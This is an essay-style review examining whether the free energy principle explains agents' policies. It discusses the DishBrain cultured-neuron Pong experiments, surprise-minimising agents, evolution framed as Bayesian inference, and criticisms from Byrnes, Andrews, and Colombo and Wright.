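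The changes over time had t values of 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. If these come from comparing the two periods within each session, the changes were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is substantial. But the sessions came from only 20 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the p-values (about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁹) are probably too small. The human cultures also began by playing worse than the controls, so some of their improvement was catching up. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this early play might have been exploratory.

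More paddle movement does not seem to explain the result, since the random-noise controls moved the paddle most but played no better. But Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game each session.

### What the neurons may have been avoiding

A follow-up experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals after hits and misses. Others received silence instead, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced and carried on after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved significantly during a session, but by the later period those that received silence were playing better than those that received no feedback.

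Kagan and colleagues read this ranking as support for their theory. The cultures learned more when the consequence of a miss was less predictable. A random restart makes the input less predictable than a continuing rally does, and random stimulation makes it even less predictable. Their reading is reasonable, and the results could have contradicted the theory.

Kagan and colleagues' measurements inside the cultures fit the theory less well. They used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and rose after the unpredictable stimulation. But it rose even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less. If the neurons were learning to avoid a rise in entropy, they should have learned at least as much from silence as from the unpredictable stimulation. The researchers accept that the entropy inside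 a culture does not mirror the entropy of its input, and call their results supportive but not conclusive.

The two feedback signals also differed in more than predictability. A hit was followed by about ten pulses in a tenth of a second, and a miss by about twenty over four seconds. The rate, the duration, the number of electrodes and the length of the interruption all changed together. Kagan and colleagues mention that rapid firing strengthens connections between neurons, so the signal after a hit might stabilise whatever connections had just produced the hit, while the stimulation after a miss might disrupt them. On this account, the neurons learn because the pulses physically change their synapses, and they need no model of the game. Free energy might still describe what happens, but it would not be the only description. To separate the accounts, one could give hits and misses the same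 number of pulses at the same average rate, and vary only how regular the pulses are.

Most of the published criticism has been about wording. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which has thirty signatories, objects to the claim that a single layer of neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) reply in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they meant the term in a technical and deflationary sense. The original article defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The reply recommends that future papers include glossaries, which would help, but readers may still take "sentience" in its usual sense when they see it in a title. One can reject the word and still accept that the rallies got longer.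 An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took roughly this view, calling the findings "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses" and no surprise.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study, compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning. It uses both mouse and human cells to check whether the learning replicates across species and preparations. But it relies on the same system, so it would share any fault in how that system delivers feedback or scores play.

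In one setup, cultured neurons play Doom and a software decoder turns their firing into moves. If the decoder could learn the game alone, the neurons would be unnecessary. R&D World ran the software without any neurons and compared an intact input signal with random and silent ones. In one set of runs, the best episode scored −100 with the intact signal, −330 with the random signal and −380 with silence. In another set, run on a laptop, the intact signal produced the only positive score of all, 160, while the random signal never did better than −600. Results varied greatly with the random seed. The decoder therefore seems to use its input, but R&D World points out that these runs cannot show that the neurons do the learning, because no neurons were involved.

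### Cultures that infer without acting

Other experiments leave action aside and test whether neurons infer the causes of their input at all. One example of such inference is blind source separation, which means recovering individual signals from mixtures without receiving any of them alone, as a listener does when picking out voices at a party. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* reports that cultures can do something similar with electrical stimulation. After stimulation with mixed signals from hidden sources, some neurons came to respond selectively to one source. The paper attributes this learning to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between neurons change according to how the neurons fire together.

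Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, asked whether such responses match those of an ideal Bayesian observer. They worked out how an ideal network would encode the hidden sources, simulated it, and related the simulated responses to the recorded ones. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, extended the approach, again with two hidden sources. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this work the most direct evidence yet that such networks perform variational Bayesian inference.

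The evidence is relevant to perception, and to the doubt about whether internal states encode beliefs, because researchers can compare the neurons' behaviour with the predictions of a particular model of inference. But a match with free energy minimisation does not exclude other descriptions of the same synaptic changes, and if Hebbian plasticity produces the match, the two descriptions may agree. The experiments also provide little evidence about policies, because the cultures could adjust their responses to the stimuli but could not change which stimuli came next.

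### Doing something well, and doing that thing

The cars and the game-playing agents are good evidence that a system can behave competently by reducing surprise, without a reward for the task. The DishBrain results suggest, less securely, that something similar may be true of neurons. The claim that reducing surprise explains which competent behaviour a system produces goes further. One way to test it is to keep the rule for reducing surprise fixed and change something else. If the behaviour changes, the rule alone did not determine it.

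Berseth and colleagues' Tetris agent fails this test because it clears rows, builds a box or builds a checkerboard depending on its initial density. The cars would fail it too if someone moved the target. For DishBrain, the test would be to give the predictable signal after misses and the unpredictable one after hits. If the theory is right, the cultures should learn to avoid the ball. That would be strong evidence that neurons avoid unpredictable input, but it would also show that the experimenters decide whether avoiding it means playing Pong well or badly. Kagan and colleagues accurately describe the behaviour as "externally defined".

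The Tetris agent that starts without an example board comes closest to an exception. It was not told to survive, but it stays alive because of how blocks fall and pile up, and because dying involves unfamiliar boards. The environment largely plays the role that a target density plays for the cars. Something similar could be true of simple organisms in a world that constantly pushes them out of their usual states. But such an account explains a policy by the environment's dynamics, the available actions and the states the agent tracks, as well as by surprise, and in the games, people designed all of these.

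| Study | What the system minimised | What it did | Who or what supplied the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston and colleagues, 2009 | Free energy, given learned expectations about its motion | Reversed up one hill and parked on the other | The researchers, who tuned the training world around x = 1 |
| Friston and Ao | Free energy, given expectations about friction | Swung to and fro until it reached the target | The researchers, through the cost function |
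| Berseth and colleagues | Surprisal under a density fitted to the current episode | Cleared Tetris rows, dodged fireballs, kept its balance | The games' dynamics and the researchers' choice of states; in imitation, an example board |
| *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* | Surprisal, alongside an energy reward | Made energy use more regular | The researchers, mainly through the energy reward |
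| Kagan and colleagues, 2022 | Unpredictable input, on the researchers' hypothesis | Kept up longer rallies in Pong | The researchers, who made misses unpredictable |
| Isomura and Friston; Isomura and colleagues | Free energy, as inferred from neural responses | Responded in line with inference about hidden sources | Nobody; the cultures had no task to perform |

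## Does evolution supply the policies?

Researchers chose the goals for the simulated cars and for the neurons that played Pong, but nobody chose a salmon's goals or the temperature at which a person starts to shiver. Friston and Ao appeal to natural selection to explain where these come from. They argue this in only a few sentences, right after admitting that they don't know where the policy comes from.

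### From species to cost functions

Friston and Ao regard a species as a random attractor, because its members keep to a characteristic set of states. They conjecture that each solution of the Fokker-Planck equation corresponds to a different species, and that there may be few solutions, since unrelated lineages sometimes evolve similar forms. They take the descent of species from earlier species by natural selection "to imply that policies are heritable", and suppose that a value or cost function can encode these policies. From then on, every agent in the paper comes with a cost function, which is zero or negative for the states in its attractor and positive for all others. Friston and Ao add that cost functions that don't produce ergodic behaviour "cannot be inherited".

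This proposal combines at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How Friston and Ao support it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Members of a population differ in their policies | They don't discuss it, though natural selection needs it |
| Transmission | Offspring tend to have their parents' policies | They infer it from the fact that species evolve |
| Compact encoding | A value or cost function is enough to pass on a policy | They stipulate it |
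| Selection for persistence | Lineages whose policies keep them in characteristic states outlast others | They argue that an agent without a random attractor cannot exist |

Whether we can infer that offspring inherit policies depends on what we mean by a policy. In Friston and Ao's sense, policies are flows, so thicker fur changes an animal's policy by slowing heat loss, which changes the flow of body temperature. It is almost trivial that evolution changes policies in this sense and that offspring inherit part of them. It doesn't follow that offspring inherit a map from states to actions, because a species could evolve thicker fur while each of its members learned how to behave from scratch.

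There is a good argument for a compact encoding, although Friston and Ao don't give it. An animal described by 20 variables with ten possible values each has 10²⁰ possible states. A human genome has about three billion letters, too few to list an action for every state. The cost function of Friston and Ao's mountain car, by contrast, contains only four numbers. But a cost function alone doesn't determine a flow, so the car's descendants would also have to inherit the form of its equation of motion. Friston and Ao suggest that the encoding is epigenetic, which usually means lasting changes in how cells use their genes, but they don't propose a mechanism.

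### What geneticists mean by heritability

To geneticists, heritability is a statistic about differences within a population. In the version breeders use, it is the share of a trait's variation that comes from the added-up effects of individual genes. If the body temperature at which people start to shiver has a variance of 0.04 °C² in some population, and these effects account for 0.01 °C² of it, the heritability is 0.25.

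One can estimate this figure by comparing children with their parents. If couples who start to shiver at 0.2 °C above the average have children who start at 0.05 °C above it, the estimate is again 0.25, provided that parents and children don't resemble each other for some other reason, such as living in the same cold house. One can also use the same figure to predict the response to selection. If only those couples had children, the next generation's average would rise by 0.05 °C.

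A trait can be inherited and still have low heritability. Nearly everyone is born with two arms because of their genes, but most of the variation in the number of arms comes from accidents. Shivering may be like this too. Friston and Ao seem to mean only that offspring get their policies from their parents, which is inheritance in the everyday sense. But natural selection requires heritable differences. If parents differ in their policies but their children don't differ in the same way, removing some of the parents doesn't change the policies of the next generation.

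To test whether an animal inherits a policy, researchers would have to separate it from the parents who might teach it. If hand-reared birds that had never migrated flew south-west in autumn, as their parents did, that would be good evidence of inheritance. Researchers could then breed from the birds that flew furthest west. If the offspring also flew further west, that would show that the differences between birds are heritable.

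Neither result would show that the birds inherit a cost function. One test would be to release some of them 500 km east of home. If they still fly south-west, they have probably inherited a rule for action. If they correct their course and reach the usual wintering ground, they have inherited something more like a cost function, which makes a place attractive without specifying the route. Friston and Ao report no evidence of either kind.

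### Ten generations of Bayes' rule

The replicator equation describes natural selection in its simplest form. If a type makes up a share q of the population and has fitness w, meaning the average number of offspring it leaves, its share in the next generation is

q′ = q w / w̄,

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose two types start with equal shares, and their fitnesses are 1.0 and 0.8.

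| Generation | Share of the type with fitness 1.0 | Share of the type with fitness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, points out that this equation has the same form as Bayes' theorem. The current share corresponds to the prior probability, fitness to the likelihood, and the new share to the posterior. For example, suppose a bag is equally likely to contain only white balls or 80% white balls. Someone draws a ball ten times, putting it back each time, and it is always white. The probability that the bag contains only white balls is now 90%, as in the table.

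Campbell describes a device that Francis Galton built for an 1877 lecture on heredity. Beads in the top compartment represent the parents' traits. They fall past a divider whose shape represents the fitness of each trait. The divider sends some beads out of sight, and the rest show the distribution of traits in the next generation. Statisticians have since adopted the device to teach Bayes' theorem.

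One can also write the update as minimising a free energy, defined as the divergence of the new shares from the old ones, minus the average logarithm of fitness under the new shares. In the example, leaving the shares at 50% each gives a free energy of 0.112. The minimum is 0.105, at shares of 56% and 44%, which are the shares in generation 1. The match is exact for any number of types, as long as offspring are copies of their parents.

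### Genotypes as models of the world

In Bayesian model selection, statisticians score each model by its evidence, the probability it gave to the data, and favour the model with the highest score. Campbell treats a genotype, the set of genes an organism carries, as such a model. The genotype gives the organism its prior beliefs, the organism's life is an experiment that tests them, and natural selection keeps the models with the most evidence. For example, a bacterium from a hot spring fails in a cool pond because its genotype gave it a prior belief that the water would be hot.

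In *A Multi-scale View of the Emergent Complexity of Life*, Hesp, Ramstead and colleagues take the same view and propose free energy as a universal proxy for fitness. If they are right, natural selection would favour organisms with low free energy, and so would supply the priors that active inference needs. But their proposal does not follow from the match between the replicator equation and Bayes' theorem, because the likelihood in the replicator equation is a number of offspring, while an organism's free energy depends on how well its own model predicts its sensations.

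An agent can keep its average surprisal low and still die. The fish from the first example stays in the river and has an average surprisal of 0.34. If its prior probabilities are swapped, so that it stays on the bank, the average is 0.51. Most of this difference arises because the fish's skin is less reliable on land. If the skin were right nine times in ten in both places, both averages would be 0.35, but the fish on the bank would still suffocate.

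If a real fish's model also covers the oxygen in its blood, suffocation is surprising as long as both fish inherit a model that favours high oxygen. A fish on the bank whose model favoured low oxygen would not be surprised, but it would still die. Selection removes such fish because they leave no offspring, which could explain why the surviving fish have models on which suffocation is surprising. But this explanation starts from reproduction, with low free energy as the result.

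Hesp and colleagues say only that a population "likely" maximises its fitness by minimising its collective free energy. They also point out that comparing free energies predicts fitness only between organisms with similar models in similar niches. This limits free energy's use as a universal measure of fitness, and the example of the two fish suggests that the comparison can fail even between similar organisms.

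### Lives inside lineages

Friston, Friedman and colleagues, including Campbell, develop the idea most fully in *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* (2023). The paper describes evolution as a slow random dynamical system and an individual life as a fast one. A whole lifetime counts as an instant on the evolutionary timescale.

Two mathematical operations connect the scales. The first keeps only the organism's starting conditions and the parameters of its flow, which stay fixed, or nearly fixed, during its lifetime. The paper calls these the extended genotype, and they include the conditions an embryo needs as well as its genes. The second groups organisms into populations according to which of them influence each other, so a single population can contain both animals and plants.

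The central assumption is a condition that the paper calls variational fitness. It says that, when evolution has reached a steady state, the probability of finding a genotype is proportional to the probability of the path its carriers follow through life. The paper calls the surprisal of that path its action, A, and treats −A as fitness. If the condition holds, the genotype g changes according to

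dg/dt = (Q − Γ)∇A + noise.

This has the same form as Friston and Ao's flow, with −A in place of value and the opposite sign convention for Q. Genotypes therefore tend to drift towards lower action. Over its lifetime, each organism behaves as if it were minimising free energy under the model its genotype gives it. On this reading, an organism infers the state of its surroundings, while its lineage learns the parameters of the model.

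The assumption differs from the replicator equation, although they share vocabulary. Suppose the lives of one genotype are 1.25 times as probable as those of another, the same ratio as between fitnesses of 1.0 and 0.8. If these are the only two genotypes, the condition gives them steady shares of 56% and 44%. Under the replicator equation, the fitter type reaches 90% in ten generations and continues towards 100%. Both types can keep constant shares only if something such as mutation continually replenishes the less fit one, and the shares then depend on how often it does so.

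Friston and colleagues turn the theory into a recipe for simulations:

1. Draw a set of genotypes from some initial distribution.
2. Let each organism live out its life by active inference.
3. After a suitable period, add up its free energy to get a fitness score.
4. Adjust the genotypes in the direction that lowers the total, with some noise, and repeat.

Total surprisal depends on how long the life lasts. At an average surprisal of 0.35 per observation, a fish that dies after ten observations has a total of 3.5, and one that survives for a thousand has a total of 350, so the fish that died young gets the lower score. We can avoid this by scoring every fish over the same period, as the recipe perhaps intends, but then we have to assign a surprisal to the time after death. The time average that Hesp and colleagues use removes the effect of lifespan, but gives no credit for living longer.

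The only simulation in the 2023 paper models a single neuron with 20 synapses spread over five segments of one branch. Groups of neighbouring cells fire in a fixed sequence, sending two waves of input along the branch during each "lifetime" of 120 time units. The neuron can predict these waves only if its synapses connect to the right groups in the right order. After each lifetime, the program compares the evidence for the neuron's model with and without each synapse, and moves any synapse that doesn't help to a random new place. Over 64 such generations, free energy fell and the synapses settled into a useful order.

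The simulation demonstrates well how repeated selection can find an arrangement that chance alone would almost never produce. If each of the 20 synapses could contact any one of five groups, there would be 5²⁰ arrangements, or about 95 trillion. But no organism in the simulation reproduces, and the program keeps a synapse because it lowers free energy. The simulation therefore cannot test whether organisms with low free energy leave more offspring.

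Friston and colleagues call their condition plausible and say that they "did not examine the conditions under which this assumption holds". One of the difficult cases they mention is the planarian flatworm, which reproduces by splitting and regrowing and normally has one head. Researchers can make the worms grow two heads by changing their electrical state, and the change appears to last even though their genes stay the same. One genotype can therefore have two stable body plans, and presumably two ways of behaving. Friston and colleagues suggest that the condition might still hold between such sudden events.

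### Selection needs variants to choose from

In the bag example, nobody considered the possibility that 90% of the balls were white, so its prior probability was zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, however many balls we draw. The replicator equation has the same limitation. If no members of a third type exist, its share stays at zero, even if its fitness would be 1.2.

Suppose a mutation then produces this type in one organism out of a million. If chance doesn't eliminate it early on, it takes about 76 generations to overtake a type with fitness 1.0. Selection explains the spread, but a mutation had to produce the type first. Campbell acknowledges this distinction, noting that in the Price equation, a more general description of evolution, selection tends to reduce variation while copying errors tend to increase it.

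This is not a defect in evolutionary theory. Biologists study mutation and development separately, and long runs of small changes can produce forms that no single mutation could. It is a problem for Friston and Ao's proposal only if we expect "policies are heritable" to explain how the first policy of a given kind arose. Evolution can begin only once some variants copy themselves, and anything that copies itself already has a flow.

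The 2023 synthesis represents random variation as the noise term in its equation for genotypes. Friston and colleagues admit that this term doesn't specify which biological process produces the variation, and they consider it an advantage that many processes would fit. Their recipe starts by drawing genotypes from a distribution that the modeller has to supply.

Other simulations leave out evolutionary history. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) shows that simulated cells can arrange themselves into a larger structure with its own boundary, but only if they have the right kind of generative model. The paper equates this with having prior beliefs "endowed by evolution". An evolved cell might have such priors, but the researchers wrote the ones in the simulation. The paper also states that such organisation doesn't emerge in every collection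 of coupled random systems.

### The salmon's last week

Pacific salmon hatch in a river, grow up at sea, and return to the river to spawn and die. Suppose a salmon lives for 1,460 days, of which it spends 358 in the river as a young fish, 1,095 at sea and the last 7 spawning. Strictly speaking, a salmon has no ergodic density, but we can still compare the share of its life it spends in each stage. The natural logarithm of that share is −0.3 for the sea and −5.3 for spawning. If valuable states are those the agent frequents, spawning is the least valuable stage of the salmon's life, even though no salmon would exist without it.

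A hypothetical mutant spends as long in the river when young as the ordinary salmon does, then stays at sea for six years and never spawns. It lives 1,088 days longer. If these broad stages are counted as its states, its entropy is also lower, 0.41 compared with 0.59 for the ordinary salmon, because it spends more of its life in one place. The mutant does better by the standards of persistence and low entropy, but it leaves no offspring, so selection removes its policy after one generation.

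The claim that cost functions without ergodic behaviour "cannot be inherited" therefore seems wrong if it is about individuals. Salmon inherit a policy that leads to their death. A human cost function that made people stop eating at 70 could also pass easily from parents to children. Conversely, an animal can keep its temperature, weight and blood sugar steady for decades and still be sterile. Even when a policy reduces fitness, selection usually makes it rarer over time, as in the table above, but individuals can still inherit it.

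Hesp and colleagues accept that organisms are only locally ergodic, and only until they die. They say that reproduction overcame this problem early in the history of life, because it lets organisms pass on information about how to build and run a body before their own falls apart. They also note that selection can act through relatives. A sterile worker ant has no offspring, but her work helps the queen produce more ants that share many of her genes.

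Friston and colleagues apply the steady state to the lineage rather than the individual. A salmon never becomes an egg again, but its descendants keep passing through the egg stage, so the life cycle recurs. They also say that the action is lower for paths on which an organism gets opportunities to reproduce, and that keeping its body in order is only one part of this. On this account, the path of a salmon that returns to its river has a low action, and spawning can matter even if it takes little time.

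This reply works for the salmon, but it changes the theory. Low action now includes whatever leads to reproduction, not just keeping to familiar states, and we find out what leads to reproduction by studying which fish leave offspring. The mutant is still a problem because each path's probability depends on the genotype of the fish that follows it. Given the mutant's genotype, staying at sea may be just as probable as returning to the river is for an ordinary salmon. The fitness condition would then make the two genotypes equally common, which they can't be if only one breeds.

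*Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* and *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* both make the link to reproduction explicit. The first, published in 2025, shows that an organism with a wrong model of its environment wastes energy in proportion to the divergence between the model's probabilities and the real ones. A population with the wrong model also grows more slowly, by an amount determined by the same divergence. The paper concludes that an evolving population performs Bayesian inference if reproductive rate is proportional to the thermodynamic free energy that an organism converts into work. This condition may hold for a bacterium that divides whenever it has absorbed enough food, but it doesn't hold for the mutant salmon, which eats well for years and never breeds.

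*Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) includes the number of offspring in a free energy for the whole population, and describes natural selection as "active Bayesian model selection". The derivation allows an extra term, which can be any function of an organism's genes and observations, and the paper interprets it as "an arbitrary evolution rule". If the rule is arbitrary, minimising free energy doesn't determine what evolution selects for, and the link to real reproduction has to come from biology.

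### What does free energy add to selection?

Friston and Ao conclude that the free energy principle requires optimising an agent's priors as well as its actions and perceptions. If natural selection optimises the priors over many generations, a biologist could reasonably ask why the account needs free energy. The replicator equation gives the shares in the table from the fitnesses alone, and writing it as a minimisation of free energy gives the same shares.

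The evolutionary theorist Steven Frank made a similar complaint about the comparison with Bayes. Campbell quotes him as saying that it had never become a framework that "contributed significantly to understanding selection". Campbell replies that the comparison lets biologists borrow results from statistics and control theory, and that it may unite natural selection with learning, cultural change and science. He concedes that just noticing the Bayesian form of the existing equations doesn't produce a new formalism.

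Free energy would add more if researchers could use it to predict fitness before counting offspring. For example, they could measure how well each of two bacterial strains' internal chemistry anticipates changes in its food supply, then predict which strain will take over a shared culture and by how much. If such predictions succeeded where simpler measures such as growth rate on each food failed, they would support the claim that selection favours good models. Friston and colleagues similarly suggest trying different formulas for the action and comparing their consequences for both development and evolution.

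Active inference could also help connect the two time scales, evolution and the individual lifetime. The replicator equation takes fitness as given and doesn't describe how an animal's behaviour produces it. A model in which organisms learn, act and reproduce could show how learning changes what selection favours. Biologists can build such models without free energy, but active inference is one reasonable way to describe what happens during each life.

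### Innate and learned priors

The proposal would fail if evolution had to specify every policy in full, because a gene for fetching a coat could not have spread before coats existed. Friston and Ao avoid this problem by distinguishing innate (or "formal") priors from acquired (or "empirical") ones. The cost function is innate and stays fixed throughout life. The acquired priors are what the agent learns about its surroundings, and Friston and Ao suspect that most of the interesting questions in biology concern these.

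So the woman in the cabin might inherit a strong expectation that her blood will be near 37 °C, but learn what coats and fires do. Selection would then have to account only for the expectation. A fixed prior would also stop the animal in the famine from learning to prefer hunger. Selection gives a reason for the prior to be fixed, since animals that came to prefer hunger would have left fewer descendants.

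Hesp and colleagues give examples of such inherited expectations, which they call adaptive priors. People are disgusted by the rotten-egg smell of hydrogen sulphide even if the gas has never poisoned them, and they tend to enjoy sweet and fatty food. Lemurs and macaques born in captivity learn to fear snakes faster than they learn to fear other equally complex stimuli. This is reasonable evidence for an inherited bias, although captive birth alone doesn't rule out learning from other animals. The snake example also suggests that animals can inherit a readiness to learn, which is neither a complete policy nor a fixed cost function.

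Some of what offspring receive doesn't fit into either group. Young beavers inherit a dam their parents built. Young capuchin monkeys find the remains of palm nuts that older monkeys opened, which help them learn to open nuts themselves. Hesp and colleagues treat this as a second channel of inheritance, in which animals alter their surroundings and leave them to their descendants. This fits Friston and Ao's definition of a policy well, because a flow belongs to an organism and its environment together. A young beaver that inherits a dam therefore inherits part of its parents' policy.

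It also makes transmission harder to test. If the young beavers behave like their parents, they may have inherited a cost function, learned from their parents, or simply grown up beside the same pond. An experimenter could remove the influence of both the parents and the pond by rearing newborn beavers by hand beside a river without a dam. If they still built dams, we would have good reason to think they had inherited something that leads to dam-building, but we would still need to find out whether it was a preference for still water, a dislike of the sound of running water, or a habit of piling up sticks.

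## Is the principle an explanation of policies or a way of describing them?

If a hand-reared beaver built a dam, we would learn something about where beavers get the habit. But we could have described that beaver as minimising surprisal before the experiment began, and we could go on doing so whatever it built. Critics suspect that the free energy principle fits every policy equally well and therefore explains none of them. As an argument, the suspicion has three premises:

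1. We can describe any system with a suitable steady-state density as minimising its surprisal.
2. We construct that description from the system's own flow and noise.
3. A description that we construct from a flow can't tell us why the system has that flow and not another.

If all three are true, the principle cannot explain why an agent has its policy, in Friston and Ao's sense of an expected flow.

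The word "suitable" matters because Friston narrowed the class of systems in reply to Biehl and colleagues. The narrower class doesn't answer the argument, because it still includes both a body that regulates its temperature around 37 °C and one that does so around 20 °C.

We construct the description from the flow if the model is the steady-state density. But a prediction based on a separate measurement, such as the temperature at which a woman starts to shiver, goes beyond the behaviour it came from and could be wrong. So the argument counts against the principle, but not against every model researchers have built in its name.

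The third premise is nearly right, but persistence does explain a little. Without regulation, the temperature of the body in the example would have a standard deviation of about 37 °C after a year, so if we meet only bodies that have lasted, we should expect them to regulate their temperature. Similarly, if a club admits only people over six feet tall, the rule explains why all the members are tall, but not how any of them grew. Persistence likewise doesn't explain how bodies came to regulate their temperature, or why they would prefer 37 °C to 20 °C.

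### The thermostat quiz

The best-known informal version of the criticism is *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a blog post by Byrnes (2023), a physicist who now studies the brain. Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts its sensory inputs and learns from its errors, and he considers this a substantive claim that might be false. He objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, calling it "an unfalsifiable tautology".

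Byrnes doesn't think that calling the principle a tautology settles the matter, since every mathematical theorem is a tautology in the same sense. Noether's theorem, for example, says that if the laws of physics have a symmetry, they also have a matching conserved quantity. Someone who tried to prove that an isolated molecule keeps its angular momentum, without mentioning the theorem, would end up writing something very like its proof. Byrnes's test of a useful theorem is whether people arrive at it anyway when they try to do without it. He says that every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the free energy principle.

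Byrnes illustrates this with a thermostat. One can say that the thermostat and heater "predict" a constant temperature and make the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if the thermostat were sticky, if the heater could start only once an hour, or if two thermostats controlled one heater. If the two are set to 18 °C and 21 °C, the heater comes on below 18 °C when it needs a signal from both, and below 21 °C when it needs a signal from only one. This is easy to work out by thinking about switches, and Byrnes bets that it would be hard for anyone who thought only about predictions.

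He didn't give anyone the quiz, so this is an impression, but the example also supports the stronger point that we need to know the wiring, not just the density, to predict what happens when someone changes a setting. A heater that needs signals from both its thermostats, set to 18 °C and 21 °C, keeps a room at about the same temperature as a heater with a single thermostat set to 18 °C, so the two rooms can have the same density. Turning the 21 °C thermostat down to 16 °C cools the first room, but the second room has no such thermostat.

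Byrnes makes a similar point about a lizard that moves somewhere warm when it is cold and somewhere cool when it is hot. If a reinforcement learning algorithm in its brain produces this behaviour, he thinks we should describe it that way and not as a prediction of constant body temperature. Defenders of active inference have answered that he stipulates the algorithm, and that for a real lizard it is an open question whether reinforcement learning or active inference predicts the behaviour better. This is a good answer, since the two can lead to different actions, as with the agent that leaned away from certain food. But it is a defence of active inference as a hypothesis about lizards that might turn out to be wrong, whereas the free energy principle would hold whichever hypothesis predicted the behaviour better.

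Byrnes and his opponents also disagree about the principle's generality. Because it covers bacteria as well as people, Byrnes doubts that it is a good starting point for understanding curiosity or creativity. His opponents value this generality because it gives them one vocabulary for goals and beliefs in very different systems, including artificial ones whose design nobody knows yet. Both could be right, since a vocabulary can be useful for asking questions even if it doesn't answer them.

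Byrnes makes a more specific objection to treating perception and action as one process. He argues that learning from their failures takes different algorithms, even if one equation covers both. If the woman in the cabin predicts that her fire will last until midnight and it dies at ten, she learns exactly how wrong she was. But if she puts on a damp log and the fire dies, she doesn't learn what she should have done instead. His opponents reply that the algorithms work together in one brain, and that the whole is worth describing as well as the parts. Such a description is useful, but a large part of what a theory of policies should explain is how the brain finds good actions.

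Some defenders give up the claim that the principle leads to a theory of agents. A commenter on Byrnes's post agrees that the principle is a tautology but says that active inference isn't, and that it can't be derived from the principle. On this view, the principle merely inspired active inference and shouldn't be expected to explain where goals come from. Goals are a starting assumption of active inference, as rewards are in reinforcement learning. This position seems the most defensible, and it fits the earlier finding that expected free energy needs assumptions of its own, but it means accepting that neither theory explains the goals.

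### Equations without a subject

The philosopher Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, agrees that the principle is empty but doesn't see this as a fault. Andrews draws on a distinction between a model's structure, such as a set of equations, and its construal, which is an interpretation of what the equations are about.

In 1910, Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926, Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied and their prey had declined when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. We can check Lotka's model against observations of chemicals and Volterra's against observations of fish, but it makes no sense to ask whether the equations are true before we know what they describe.

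Andrews proposes reserving the name "free energy principle" for the mathematics and using "FEP models" for what researchers build from it. Demanding that the principle be falsifiable is then a category mistake. The distinction also explains how people can cite the same principle for and against the idea that brains represent the world, since they interpret the mathematics differently. Andrews is equally critical of proponents who write that the principle "explains" how living things resist decay.

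This answers the complaint about falsifiability, but only by accepting that the principle has no content that could explain a policy. If a model correctly predicts that a salmon will swim upriver, it does so because of what someone added to the principle, such as the preferences and the list of possible actions. Andrews reports similar views from Klein, who sees the principle as a starting point for developing explanations, and from Williams, who writes that it "does not advance a causal hypothesis".

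*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) examines the related charge that users of the principle mistake features of their models for features of the world. Even if nobody makes that mistake, a model can describe an agent's policies accurately without explaining where they come from.

### From existence to mechanism

In *First principles in the life sciences*, Colombo and Wright (2018) reconstruct the reasoning behind claims such as Friston's, in 2013, that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist". The reconstructed argument has six steps and concludes that any system that minimises free energy will keep itself intact by holding its characteristic variables within bounds.

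Friston's sentence requires that any system that persists minimises free energy. This doesn't follow even if minimising free energy is one way to persist, because there may be other ways. We can rule these out by defining free energy relative to the states in which a system persists, but then the conclusion follows from the definition.

Colombo and Wright notice a similar definition in the treatment of adaptation. If the density an organism should maintain is just its evolved way of life, surprising states are maladaptive by definition. They borrow an example from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a wolf that finds far more deer than usual should eat only its customary amount. An observer could find out whether the unusual meal did the wolf good by measuring its health or offspring, but not if "good" had been defined as "usual".

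Their main concern is mechanism. Many philosophers hold that we explain a biological phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it and showing how they work together. For shivering, those parts would include temperature receptors, nerves and muscles, none of which appear in the principle.

Proponents can reply that predictive coding supplies the mechanism. In this theory, higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower levels, which send back the errors in those predictions. Colombo and Wright explain why philosophers who favour mechanistic explanations would not accept this reply. Other algorithms could minimise the same quantity, the evidence for predictive coding is inconclusive, and bacteria and plants have no hierarchy of neurons to run it. Even if predictive coding turned out to be correct everywhere, the explanation would come from it rather than from the free energy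 principle.

Proponents can also deny that every explanation needs a mechanism. Biologists sometimes explain a trait by showing that it is the best solution to some problem, and leave the mechanism for later. Suppose they calculate from the energy a starling uses in flight that it should carry four insects back to its nest, and it does carry four. They have learned something about starlings, because it might have carried two. The example works because they can calculate the best load without first watching the starling. If they defined the best load as the one the starling usually carries, then whatever it usually carried would count as best.

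Colombo and Wright think the principle may serve as an idealised account of what a system needs to maintain itself, alongside approaches that study mechanisms or whole organisms. They don't conclude that biologists should abandon it.

### Least action

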